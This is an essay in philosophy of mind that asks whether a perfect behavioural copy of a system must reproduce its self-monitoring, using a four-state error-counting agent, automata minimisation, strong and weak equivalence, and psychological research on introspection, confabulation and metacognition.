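# Whether a perfect behavioural copy of a mind must reproduce its self-monitoring

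## The question and a small example

A behavioural copy of a system is a second system that gives the same output as the original after every possible history of inputs. The two systems are behaviourally equivalent, but they can differ greatly in their implementation, meaning the parts, program or material that produce the behaviour. For example, a lift controller made of relays and one that runs on a microprocessor can open and close the doors on exactly the same occasions.

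Many systems also keep track of themselves. A student who has just made three slips in her arithmetic slows down and starts checking her work, and if a friend asks whether she trusts her last answer, she says no. Self-monitoring here means that a system tracks its own internal states or performance and uses the result. A behavioural copy of the student would react to every question and event as she would. Must it keep track of its own slips, or could it match all her responses without doing so? Philosophers have mostly asked whether such a copy would be intelligent or conscious. Whether it would monitor itself is a narrower question and easier to make exact, because it arises even for a very simple machine.

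### An agent that counts its errors

The machine accepts three inputs: "right", "wrong" and "how sure are you?". It keeps an error count, which starts at 0. Each "wrong" raises the count by one unless it is already 3, and each "right" lowers it by one unless it is already 0. The machine gives no visible response to either input. When asked "how sure are you?", it answers "sure" if the count is 0 or 1 and "unsure" if the count is 2 or 3, and the count does not change.

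| Error count | Count after "wrong" | Count after "right" | Answer to "how sure are you?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | sure |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | sure |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | unsure |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | unsure |

Philosophers of mind call a list like this a machine table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives each entry as a state and an input, followed by the resulting state and output.

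The order of the verdicts matters as well as their number. After "wrong", "wrong", "right", the count is 1 and the agent answers "sure". After "right", "wrong", "wrong", the count is 2 and the agent answers "unsure", because the early "right" could not lower a count that was already at its floor.

This is a minimal kind of self-monitoring. Somebody else has to point out the agent's mistakes, but the count tracks how the agent has been doing, and the agent uses the count when it answers. The answer is a self-report, an output that describes the system's own state. Calling it that does not assume that the agent feels unsure of anything.

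What must a system contain if it always answers as this agent does? Here "always" means in every possible conversation, including those that never take place. Suppose someone says "wrong" twice and then asks the question, and the agent answers "unsure". A tape with two silences followed by the word "unsure" reproduces that conversation. If the second verdict had been "right", the agent would have answered "sure", but the tape would still have played "unsure". Of the 27 possible conversations with three inputs, the tape gets exactly one right.

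So a perfect copy has to match the original on inputs that never arrive as well as on those that do. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, put the same demand into a behavioural definition of intelligence that he then set out to refute. Under that definition, the system must be disposed to respond sensibly to anything the questioner might have said. The demand also matters in a dispute over what it takes for a physical object to run a program. Hilary Putnam had argued that any ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. His method was to take the physical states the rock passes through between 12:00 and 12:07 and label them, in order, with the states the automaton would pass through. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that the labels capture only the path the automaton takes on one run. A real implementation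 must also have the transitions that this run never used, so that if the system had been in another state, it would have moved on as the automaton prescribes. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, call it a "cheap trick" to read a computation off one recorded run.

Observation alone cannot certify a perfect copy. A device might match the error-counting agent for a million inputs and differ on the next, so the claim of equivalence has to rest on knowledge of the device's design or on a stipulation. In *Canonical Functionalism*, Kanai and Ma (2026) define behaviour as the complete profile of outputs over all possible input histories. They accept that this is an idealisation and that any empirical application will need an approximate version. Equivalence also depends on what counts as an input and what counts as an output. If the output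 includes the speed of an answer, a device that gives the same answers more slowly is not a perfect copy.

### Three questions about a copy

Suppose there are two copies of the agent, ignoring differences in speed. One stores the count in a pair of on-off switches, whose four combinations stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The other keeps no count but writes down every verdict in order. Only when someone asks how sure it is does it go through the list from the beginning, work out what the count would be, answer and erase its working. With enough paper, this logging copy answers exactly as the agent does after every possible history.

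A perfect copy must carry at least the information in the agent's error count, because the agent's behaviour provably requires four distinct states. The logging copy's list determines the count and contains much more information besides. But a copy need not hold everything the original holds, only what would show in some possible response. Kanai and Ma describe a machine with four internal states that reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs "even" or "odd" according to the number of 1s so far. Two states would be enough, because the other two only let the machine track whether the number of 0s has been even or odd, and no output depends on that. Similarly, if the error-counting agent also kept a tally of how often people had questioned it, and the tally never affected an answer, a perfect copy could leave the tally out.

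Whether the copy must run the same process is a separate question. In the original, each verdict changes a running count as it arrives. The logging copy only stores the verdicts, and between questions nothing in it assesses how it is doing. One might say that it monitors itself only when somebody asks, or that it never monitors itself and merely reconstructs what a monitor would have found. The two designs also respond differently to interference. For systems that model themselves, Kanai and Ma recommend changing the variable that carries the self-model and observing the effects on confidence, memory and action. If someone changes the original's count from 0 to 3, its next answer changes from "sure" to "unsure", and two verdicts of "right" are then enough to change it back. The logging copy has no count to change, so one would have to forge entries in its list to get the same effect.

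Whether the logging copy is correct when it answers "unsure" depends on what the word means. If it means that the verdicts so far have gone badly enough to bring the agent's rule to 2 or 3, the answer is as true of the copy as of the original. If it means that a counter inside the speaker now stands at 2 or 3, the answer is true of the original and false of the copy, though both give the same answer on the same occasions. The agent's behaviour does not settle which meaning is right, so someone has to decide what the report is about before asking whether the copy preserves it.

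The logging copy therefore passes the test for information and fails the test for process. Whether it passes the test for truth depends on what a word means. An argument that a perfect copy "must monitor itself" may establish one of these three points and leave the other two open.

### Behaviourism, functionalism and the zombie

Analytical behaviourists would resist some of this separation. They hold that to attribute a belief or a pain to someone is to describe what that person would do in various situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes this thesis about meaning from other behaviourist doctrines, such as the methodological rule that psychologists should study behaviour and leave inner states alone. On the analytical view, a behavioural copy has every mental state that the original has, because mental words describe nothing beyond behaviour and dispositions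 to behave. If "keeps track of its mistakes" is a mental description of this kind, then the logging copy keeps track of its mistakes, whatever mechanism it uses.

The usual objection is that the same behaviour can accompany different inner states. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) retells Putnam's story of the super-Spartans, who feel pain as other people do but have trained themselves to suppress every sign of it. An analytical behaviourist has to say that they are not in pain. Block noticed that such cases are less of a problem for a behavioural account of intelligence. A person can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could pretend perfectly, under any questioning, to be intelligent. Block nevertheless held that two systems could match in all their actual and potential behaviour while only one of them was intelligent,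 because of how each processed information. His example was a machine that looks up its replies in a stored list of conversations. It is similarly hard to see how a system that does not track its errors could give all the answers of one that does. The logging copy supports a more modest version of Block's claim, because it needs the information but can do without the running count.

Some current work still relies on behaviour, though less heavily. In *Beyond computational equivalence*, Palminteri and Wu (2026) treat consciousness as a hidden process rather than as behaviour itself. They think researchers may infer it when it helps to explain and predict what a system does, without first finding the same computation in the system. Their rule would favour attributing self-monitoring to anything that answered as a self-monitor does, at least until someone looked inside and found a better explanation.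 Chandaria and colleagues caution that a system trained to reproduce human talk will report inner states whether or not it has them, so its reports are much weaker evidence than usual. A behavioural copy is the extreme case, because it must match the original's reports to count as a copy.

Functionalists identify a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states, regardless of what it is made of. In the agent, a count of 2 is the state that changes to 3 after "wrong", changes to 1 after "right", and produces the answer "unsure" when someone asks. The copy with two switches plainly has such a state. The logging copy is harder to classify. No single part of it plays the role, but if we sort all its possible lists into four groups by the count each would yield, inputs move the copy between groups exactly as the machine table specifies.

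Functionalists can disagree about whether copying a mind's behaviour is enough to reproduce its mental states. Kanai and Ma proposed that it is. Under their canonical functionalism, two internal states are the same functional state if every possible future input would produce the same outputs from both, so any two behaviourally equivalent systems have the same functional structure. In a later paper, they judged this definition incomplete as a basis for theories of consciousness because it ignores internal mechanisms, and they extended it to cover the effects of internal interventions. A functionalist who accepts the extension will attribute the original's mental states to a functional isomorph, a system whose parts correspond one to one with the original's and have the same causal relations, but are made of different material. That functionalist need not attribute those states to a system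 that copies only the original's behaviour.

Philosophical zombies are much closer copies than either of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* defines a zombie as an imaginary creature physically identical to a human being but without conscious experience. Philosophers use zombies to argue that the physical facts do not determine the facts about consciousness. Behaviourists and functionalists must deny that zombies are possible, since a zombie would meet every behavioural and functional condition for having a mind. But a zombie has the same brain as its human twin, so if the human's brain tracks errors and adjusts to them, the zombie's does too. The thought experiment therefore gives no example of a copy without self-monitoring. It does raise a question about whether self-reports are true. A zombie that smells coffee and says it loves the smell seems to be talking about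 an experience it does not have, and it is not obvious whether it is mistaken, lying or neither. The error-counting agent avoids this difficulty because its answers concern a count, which anyone can check.

### Monitoring oneself and examining oneself

The agent could store the count in switches, beads or marks on paper and give the same answers, so it doesn't need to know how the count is stored to give them. Self-monitoring gives a system facts about its state or performance while it works. Self-examination is a system's inspection of its own implementation, by reading its program or looking at its hardware. The student monitors herself when she notices her slips, and would be examining herself if she studied a scan of her own brain. Either can occur without the other. The agent monitors itself but cannot examine itself, while a program that reads its own source file may keep no record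 of how well it is doing.

Chandaria and colleagues draw a related distinction between having access to one's own states, so that one can reason with or report them, and modelling oneself as an object distinct from the rest of the world. The agent has a little of this access but no such model of itself. Self-examination requires more than either, since a person can have a detailed picture of herself as one person among others and still know nothing about neurons.

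The difference matters in practice for copies. If the agent and its logging copy each open their own casing and report what is there, the agent will report a counter and the copy will report a long list of verdicts. These reports are compatible with behavioural equivalence, which requires the same outputs only for the same inputs, because the agent and the copy have seen different things.

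## Degrees of behavioural equivalence

No conversation could distinguish the error-counting agent from its logging copy, although inspecting their internals would. A tape of a single conversation also matches the agent, but much more weakly. The table orders five kinds of match from weakest to strongest, for an agent that stores its count in two relays (switches that an electromagnet opens and closes). A system that matches the agent in one of these ways also matches it in all the weaker ways.

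| Relation to the agent | A system that meets it | How that system fails the next relation |
|---|---|---|
| Same transcript | A tape of one conversation | It plays the same tape when the verdicts change |
| Same results on a finite test | A logging copy with paper for only 100 verdicts | It ignores every verdict after the hundredth |
| Same output after every input history | A logging copy with unlimited paper | It has no part that corresponds to the running count |
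| Functional isomorphism | A copy with two wooden levers in place of the relays | A magnet disturbs the relays but not the levers |
| Same response to every internal intervention | A second agent, made from the same materials to the same plan | There is no stronger relation in the list |

The copy with a short sheet of paper passes every test with at most 100 verdicts. But if someone says "right" a hundred times and then "wrong" twice, the agent becomes unsure, while the copy remains sure because it has no room to record the last two verdicts.

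A finite test can establish full behavioural equivalence if the tester knows the maximum number of states the device could have, which is knowledge of its design. To see why, we can pool the states of both machines and group those that respond alike to every single input, then to every sequence of two inputs, then three, and so on. Once adding an input splits no group, longer sequences won't split any either. With N states in the pool, the splitting must therefore end by the time the sequences are N − 1 inputs long. If the agent has four states and the other device has at most ten, it is enough to test the roughly 1.6 million sequences of 13 inputs, provided the tester can restart both machines before each one. A test of this size would not detect the copy with the short sheet, because that copy has more than 10³⁰ states, one for each list that the sheet could hold.

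Whether two systems are functionally isomorphic depends on how finely a theory describes their parts. Putnam counted two systems as functionally isomorphic if a one-to-one mapping between them made both of them models of the same psychological theory. His example was a computer with electrical components and another with cogs and wheels. An agent with a four-position dial is isomorphic to the agent with two relays under a theory that mentions only "the count", but not under one that treats each relay as a separate part, because the dial has no part that corresponds to one relay.

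Other rankings widen the range of behaviour before adding internal function. Harnad's *Minds, Machines and Turing* describes a series of Turing tests that starts with toy fragments of human ability, then covers everything a pen pal can do in writing, then everything a robot can do with a body, and finally internal function. A pen-pal copy of the student who checks her arithmetic could leave out anything that shows only in her face or hands. Chandaria and colleagues use five levels of description: behavioural, computational, intrinsic causal-structural, organismic, and organism-environment. The last two include the body and its surroundings, which matter to some theories of consciousness but add nothing to an account of how the agent counts.

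### The minimal machine

Behaviour alone fixes a certain amount of internal structure, and automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines, gives an exact account of how much. In the notation that Kanai and Ma use, a system has a set of states *X*, a starting state *x*₀, a transition function δ and an output function *o*. The transition function takes a state and an input to the next state. The output function takes a state to the output that the system gives in it. Write *b*(*x*, *w*) for the output the system gives if it starts in state *x* and then receives the series of inputs *w*. Two states *x* and *y* are equivalent when

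*b*(*x*, *w*) = *b*(*y*, *w*) for every possible series of inputs *w*.

Nothing anyone could say to the system from now on would reveal which of the two states it had been in.

If we drop the states that the system can never reach and merge those that are equivalent, we get a smaller machine, which mathematicians call the quotient. The merger causes no conflicts, because equivalent states stay equivalent after the same input. If "wrong" took *x* and *y* to states that some later conversation could separate, then "wrong" followed by that conversation would separate *x* from *y*, so they would not have been equivalent. The quotient is the minimal machine for the original system's behaviour, meaning that it gives the same outputs and no machine that does so has fewer states.

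Kanai and Ma attach each output to a state, so the output lasts as long as the system remains in that state. The error-counting agent produces an output only when a question arrives. The finite automata in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, an essay by Chalmers, suit the agent better because they attach outputs to transitions, as its machine table does. The test for equivalence still works if *b*(*x*, *w*) stands for the response to the last input in *w*. In Kanai and Ma's format, the agent would need eight states because it would also have to record whether it had just answered or stayed silent, but the four counts would still be distinct.

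The mathematics is older than its use in the philosophy of mind. In 1957 John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem about machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. Two strings are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always gives the same result. A finite machine can make these decisions exactly when the strings fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest deterministic machine has one state for each class. Kanai and Ma credit this work and claim novelty only for applying it to functionalism. *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (2024) gives the version for systems with arbitrary outputs, in which the states of the canonical system match the classes of input histories one to one. *Dimension reduction in recurrent networks by canonicalization* (2020) proves a related result for a broad class of systems that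 includes recurrent networks, which have feedback loops. If the influence of inputs from the distant past fades, such a system has a canonical version that is unique apart from relabelling, though it may need infinitely many dimensions.

A copy's internal states may be nothing like the original's, so we have to compare input histories instead. Suppose the original would respond differently to some further input sequence *z* after history *u* than after history *v*. If the copy were in the same state after both histories, it would respond to *z* the same way each time, and at least one response would be wrong. An exact copy must therefore be in different states after any two histories that would lead the original to respond differently to the same later inputs.

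This yields a map from the states the copy can reach to the states of the minimal machine. Each state of the copy is mapped to the state the minimal machine is in after the same history. If several histories leave the copy in one state, they all give the same result, because they must have all their future outputs in common. The map covers the whole minimal machine, since the copy is in some state after every history. It also respects transitions, in that an input that moves the copy from one state to another moves the minimal machine between the corresponding states. So the copy has at least as many states as the minimal machine, and it keeps every distinction that could affect a future output.

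For the error-counting agent, three short conversations are enough to show which distinctions those are.

| Error count | Ask at once | Say "wrong", then ask | Say "right", then ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | sure | sure | sure |
| 1 | sure | unsure | sure |
| 2 | unsure | unsure | sure |
| 3 | unsure | unsure | unsure |

No two rows are the same, so no two counts are equivalent. The agent can reach all four counts by hearing "wrong" up to three times. Its machine table is therefore minimal, and every exact copy needs at least four states, or two bits of memory. A copy that stored only "sure" or "unsure" would fail, even though that is all it ever has to say about itself, because it must also store how close it is to changing its answer. In the logging copy, the lists "wrong" and "wrong, wrong, right" are different states, but both map to a count of 1.

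The number four depends on the interface, meaning the inputs and outputs we allow. If nobody could say "right", an agent with a count of 2 or 3 would always answer "unsure", and a copy could merge the two. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that a theorist has to choose the system's boundary, its interface and the permitted interventions. They hold that once these are chosen, how the system would behave determines which states are equivalent, whatever an observer calls them. That seems right for the agent, since we can call a count of 2 "mild doubt" or "state C" without changing any row of the table.

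### What an exact copy can change

The theorem allows a copy to hold these distinctions in any form. A bead on a short wire with four positions can hold them. If "right" pushes the bead to the left when it is already at 0, the end of the wire stops it, so the rule that the count never falls below 0 is built into the wire's shape. A program that does the same job might have an explicit instruction to check for 0 first. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, draws a similar contrast between implicit and explicit rules. The human visual system interprets images as though it assumed that light usually comes from above, but nobody believes that it consults a statement saying so. Sherlock Holmes, by contrast, uses his beliefs about criminals when he weighs a clue.

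The theorem also does not guarantee that the information is easy to extract. The logging copy has to work through its list to find the count, and a copy could even encrypt the list. The copy carries the count only in the sense that some rule maps its state to the right number.

An exact behavioural copy can lack some of the original's self-monitoring. Suppose the agent stores its count three times, compares the three numbers after every input and corrects any that disagrees with the other two. It is checking its own memory and acting on the result. But as long as nothing breaks, no series of inputs can make the numbers disagree, so no answer depends on the check, and the quotient drops all the states in which they disagree. A copy that stores the count once will give the same answers in every conversation. The difference appears only when a fault corrupts a stored number. The original then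 corrects the number, while the copy may start to give wrong answers.

In a deterministic machine with a fixed starting state, the input history determines the machine's state, so a theorem about what has happened to the system is also about the system itself. But if the student's attention lapsed at random, two students with identical pasts could be in different states, and a copy could match only the probabilities of their responses. Kanai and Ma's theorem covers only deterministic systems, but they compare their construction with one that groups histories when they give the same probabilities for the future. That construction comes from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction in complex systems.

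### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished between matching a system's behaviour and matching its process. The terms "weak equivalence" and "strong equivalence" date back to at least 1974, when Rosenberg and Mackintosh discussed them in *Strong, Weak, and Functional Equivalence in Machine Simulation*. Pylyshyn calls two theories weakly equivalent when they specify different mechanisms that produce the same input-output behaviour. Strong equivalence requires the same cognitive states, in an order determined by the same rules, but not the same neurophysiology. The logging copy is thus weakly equivalent to the agent, and the copy with wooden levers is strongly equivalent to it.

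Deciding whether two systems take the same steps requires knowing what counts as a single step. Cognitive scientists call a system's basic operations its functional architecture, and LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* describes these operations as the primitives from which algorithms are built. An operation that is basic in one machine may be a long routine in another.

Strong equivalence also comes in several levels of detail. At the coarsest, Pylyshyn says, only the combined effect of a set of rules has to be right. A finer comparison requires the set to divide into the right groups of rules. At a finer level still, each rule corresponds to something in the system, so a system with 40 rules differs from one with 30 even if they behave alike. At the finest, the symbols within each rule correspond to something too. The agent's response to "right" can show how copies might differ in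 their individual rules. One copy might have four separate entries, one for each count, and another a single instruction to subtract one unless the count is 0. Their behaviour and states are the same, but only the first copy has an entry for a count of 3 that someone could delete while leaving the rest intact. Pylyshyn mentions the addition or removal of individual rules as evidence for treating them as real parts of a system.

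He also relies on timing. Suppose two theories correctly predict the same responses at the same moments, but one calculates the times from an equation, while in the other they follow from the number of operations the process needs. Psychologists would prefer the second, which explains the times by the process. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn gives the example of a calculator that takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but takes equally long to add large and small numbers. It is especially fast with the logarithm of 1. To explain these facts, we have to describe the calculator's method, including whether it stores some answers in advance.

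Timing would also expose the logging copy, which takes longer to answer as its list grows. But if response time counts as output, a perfect copy must match it, so timing cannot distinguish the copy from the original. A logging copy could avoid the delay by replacing its list, after every ten verdicts, with a shorter one that gives the same count, but this would be much closer to keeping a running count. Requiring copies to match the original's timing can therefore rule out some processes, though it may not rule out all but the original's.

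*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* disputes even the role Pylyshyn gives to timing. It argues that neither processing times nor verbal reports can favour one computational model over another unless the models' states correlate with types of brain state. Research on mental procedures would then have to be done together with research on the brain. This is a serious objection to inferring a process from timing alone, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about which process a system uses. As Pylyshyn insists, a claim can have definite truth conditions before anyone knows how to test it. We can easily test which process the logging copy uses by opening its casing.

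### Interventions inside the machine

Kanai and Ma include access to a system's internal variables in their definition of equivalence. Some theories of consciousness give a special role to feedback loops, and others to higher-order monitoring, in which a system represents its own states. The minimal machine cannot express these theories, because two systems whose outputs always agree have the same minimal machine even if only one has the loop or monitor. Kanai and Ma therefore add internal interventions, such as holding a variable at a chosen value, and internal readouts, such as a record of what another variable then does. Two states are equivalent under this richer definition only if every permitted readout would be the same under every permitted intervention and every future series of inputs. They call the result a mechanism-enriched structure. If the only interventions are ordinary inputs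 and the only readout is the system's output, this structure is the minimal machine.

Their example has two internal variables, *x* and *y*, each of which is 0 or 1. At each step the system receives an input *u*, also 0 or 1, and outputs the current value of *x*. The next value of *x* is the current value of *y*. The next value of *y* is the exclusive-or of *x* and *u*, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. The outputs distinguish all four combinations of *x* and *y*, because the current output is *x* and the next output is *y*. Any exact copy must therefore carry both values.

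Suppose *x* and *y* start at 0 and the input is always 1. The output repeats the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1. If someone holds *y* at 0 from step 1 onwards, counting the start as step 0, the output stays at 0. A device with one register for *x* and another for *y* responds the same way when someone holds its *y* register at 0.

An unfolded network has a separate component for each variable at each step, up to some fixed number of steps, and computes each component once. Within that limit, it gives the same outputs as the registers. But no single component represents *y* at every step. If we set only the component for *y* at step 1 to 0, the output is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, because the later components still work normally. To keep the output at 0, we have to set all the later *y* components to 0 too. A table that pairs input histories with outputs has no component for *y* that we could hold fixed or read.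 Kanai and Ma conclude that the three devices can share a minimal machine while their internal structures differ. Strictly, the network shares that machine only if no input series is longer than the network's step limit.

The verdict on the table is hard to dispute, but the verdict on the network depends on what counts as one intervention. A brief change to the *y* register at a given step has an exact counterpart in the network, and holding the register at 0 amounts to a series of such changes. If experimenters may set many components together, they can reproduce every result. Kanai and Ma reject the match because one change to a lasting part would then correspond to a coordinated change to many parts. The registers last and the network's components do not, but anyone who bases a theory on that difference has to explain why it matters, and Kanai and Ma leave the question open. Someone who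 thinks of a self-monitor as a lasting part that other processes read will accept only the registers. If self-monitoring requires only that information about earlier states affects later ones, the network qualifies too.

In the agent with three stored counts, changing one count reveals the repair process, which no conversation could do. If the new definition permits this intervention, it preserves a kind of self-monitoring that the minimal machine loses.

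Kanai and Ma allow only interventions that belong to the system's own physical organisation, but they concede that this doesn't single out one scale of description. A computer has stable states at the level of voltages, registers and program variables, and two computers can match at one level and differ at another. Real devices can match only approximately, so Kanai and Ma propose a measure of distance between structures and assume that a small change in structure changes the property of interest only slightly. A self-monitor with a sharp threshold can violate that assumption, since a tiny shift in voltage may turn "sure" into "unsure".

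*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) objects that the approach still abstracts from the physical system, though now to its causal structure rather than to symbolic labels. Two systems can have the same causal profile but differ in their physical constitution. Kanai and Ma can accept this. They reserve the word "duplication" for copies that also reproduce the material, and argue that consciousness does not require duplication if it depends on computation. The objection has less force against a claim about error-counting, because both wooden and metal mechanisms can count errors. But it does show why "every internal intervention" is such a strong demand. Taken literally, the phrase includes using the magnet, which disturbs the relays but not the wooden levers, so the copy with wooden levers fails. If the theory permits only changes to the positions of the relays and levers, that copy responds exactly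 as the agent does, and the relation amounts to functional isomorphism.

The line between an input and an internal intervention can move as well. Pylyshyn cites the fact that alcohol slows people's reactions as one that only their biology can explain. But people usually drink alcohol, and if a glass of wine counts as an input and speed counts as output, even a behavioural copy of the student has to slow down after the wine and keep track of how much it has had. Injecting alcohol into a silicon copy's circuits would not slow it down, or at least not in the same way, but one might dismiss that as a difference in material.

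## What self-monitoring is and how it shows in behaviour

The error-counting agent came with a machine table, so we could work out exactly which distinctions a copy had to keep, but nobody has such a table for a person. When the student who has made three slips says that she doesn't trust her last answer, a behavioural copy has to say so too. What the copy needs to get this right every time depends on how she came to say it. She may have relied on some internal sign of doubt, or she may have noticed the slips and drawn the same conclusion as a friend watching her would.

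### Reading one's own mind or interpreting it

Nichols and Stich (2004), in *Reading One's Own Mind*, distinguish detecting mental states from reasoning about them. Detecting means attributing a state to somebody, as when you realise that a friend wants ice cream. Reasoning means using such attributions to predict or explain, as when you conclude that she will walk to the corner shop. People do both with their own minds and with other people's.

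Nichols and Stich propose that people detect their own beliefs through a monitoring mechanism. Suppose someone believes that Socrates was an Athenian. The mechanism copies this belief, puts the copy into the frame "I believe that ___" and stores the result as a further belief. It uses other frames for desires and intentions. The mechanism requires no knowledge of psychology, since it only copies and embeds. But Nichols and Stich think that people reason about their own minds using the same theory of how minds work that they apply to everyone else.

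Supporters of the theory-theory think that people also use this shared theory to detect their own mental states, inferring what they themselves believe as they infer what others believe. The developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff defended this view with evidence that children come to understand their own states and other people's at about the same age. For example, three-year-olds who have been told what is in a drawer often say that they saw it, and they also tend to fail when asked how another person found out. Four-year-olds tend to answer both questions correctly.

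Nichols and Stich object that theory-theorists have not said what evidence the inference starts from. If it starts only from a person's behaviour and memories, it can't explain how someone sitting still can say what she is thinking. They cite an experiment in which people judged whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order and then described how they had done it. People reported running through strings of letters in their heads, and the time they had taken correlated with the number of letters they recalled. If the inference can draw directly on the person's beliefs and desires, the theory is unnecessary.

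The philosopher Peter Carruthers avoids this dilemma by giving the interpreter more evidence. He argues that people understand themselves with the same faculty they use to understand others, but that this faculty also receives their own inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings. It has no direct access to their beliefs, judgements or decisions. On this account, the person comparing R and P silently recites "L, M, N, O, P", and she interprets this much as she would interpret someone else saying the same letters aloud.

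One difficulty for Carruthers is that interpreting other people seems to require access to one's own beliefs. To work out when a well-read friend thinks the Battle of Hastings took place, most of us would start from our own belief about the date. If the faculty can use that belief to understand the friend, it is unclear why it can't also report the belief as one's own. Brain disorders might help settle the matter, because a separate monitoring mechanism could fail while the ability to understand others survived, or the reverse. Nichols and Stich suggest that certain cases of schizophrenia and autism may fit this pattern, but Carruthers disputes this.

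### Mistaken reasons

The best-known evidence that people interpret themselves comes from the reasons they give for their choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed earlier experiments and added several of their own. In one, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. A survey of 378 people with four different nightgowns also showed a preference for the right. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected them when the interviewer suggested it.

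In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions, including one that asked them to name a detergent. Learning a relevant pair doubled how often they gave the expected answer, such as "Tide" for the detergent, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

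Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a response look for a plausible cause of it, using the same rules they would apply to a stranger. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file that varied in five details, including whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had seen no file guessed what the effects would be. Across the four ratings, the women's average reports correlated with the observers' average guesses at between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were very accurate about what affected the intelligence ratings, but neither did well on the other three. The women's reports of what made them like the applicant correlated with the real effects at −0.31.

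Based on this result, Nisbett and Wilson proposed a stricter test of self-knowledge. A correct report shows awareness of one's own mental processes only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess from a general description of the situation. To pass, a person needs privileged access, which is access to facts about herself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks. Researchers now also look for privileged access in language models.

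The evidence has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson listed themselves. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. An influence can double the frequency of an answer without being its main cause, so a student who attributed the answer to the Tide box could have been right. Critics who reanalysed the job-applicant experiment objected to its statistical tests and concluded that the women had some access to their own mental processes.

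Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a more direct method, changing the choice that people had to explain. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then showed them the chosen face and asked for their reasons, but on some trials they secretly showed the other face instead. Participants failed to notice conspicuous switches and gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected. The team called this choice blindness. A summary by the British Psychological Society reports that the reasons for real and switched choices did not differ in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. Petter Johansson, who led the study, told the society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the switch and were afraid to mention it.

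Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, used reports from choice blindness to revisit Nisbett and Wilson's question. On a switched trial, a reason that fits only the face the person didn't choose can't come from a memory of the decision. But people may not invent their reasons on ordinary trials, since they might consult memory when it agrees with what is in front of them and improvise when it doesn't. People give similar reasons on both kinds of trial, which is evidence against this suggestion but doesn't refute it.

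Nichols and Stich accept Nisbett and Wilson's results but attribute them to errors of reasoning. The shopper correctly detects that she prefers the right-hand pair of stockings but is wrong about what caused the preference. She may be reporting a real belief, formed while she was deciding, that this pair has the finer knit. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related complaint about the stockings study, arguing that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

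There is also evidence that people can describe how they choose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several respects, as rental homes do, and then reported how they had decided. The team fitted computational models to the choices to infer how people had made them, and compared the results with the reports. Accuracy varied a good deal, but many people were highly accurate, more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. *People confabulate with high confidence* offers a way to reconcile such results with choice blindness, which is that people may have reasonable access to what drives a decision when the internal evidence behind it is strong, but confidently make up a reason when it is weak.

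So people often infer the causes of their choices, sometimes wrongly. This is compatible with all three accounts, because even Nichols and Stich hold that people use a theory to explain what caused their choices. The experiments provide much less evidence about how people know what they currently believe or want.

### Confidence without insight

The student's remark was about whether her answer was right, which is easier to check than her reasons for giving it. Psychologists call the evaluation of one's own mental performance metacognition. Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, reviewed evidence that a person's skill at a task may not match her skill at judging how well she has done it.

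Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, looked for this separation in people with brain damage. Seven participants had lesions that included the front of the prefrontal cortex, eleven had temporal lobe lesions, and nineteen had no lesion. In 200 trials of a visual task, they saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and said which contained more. In 200 trials of a memory task, they said which of two words had been on a list they had studied. In both tasks, they rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 6.

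The researchers then scored how well each person's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, given how well the person did the task. A score of 1 is ideal according to signal detection theory, a standard mathematical model of such decisions.

| Group | Correct dot judgements | Average confidence about dots | Confidence score for dots | Confidence score for words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal lesions | 65.9% | 3.91 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
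| Temporal lobe lesions | 65.6% | 3.83 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| No lesion | 64.6% | 4.15 | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The computer adjusted the number of dots to keep everyone at a similar success rate. The groups needed about the same difference in dots to reach that rate, so the prefrontal patients saw the dots as well as the others did. They were also about as confident overall, but their confidence in each answer was a less reliable guide to whether it was right.

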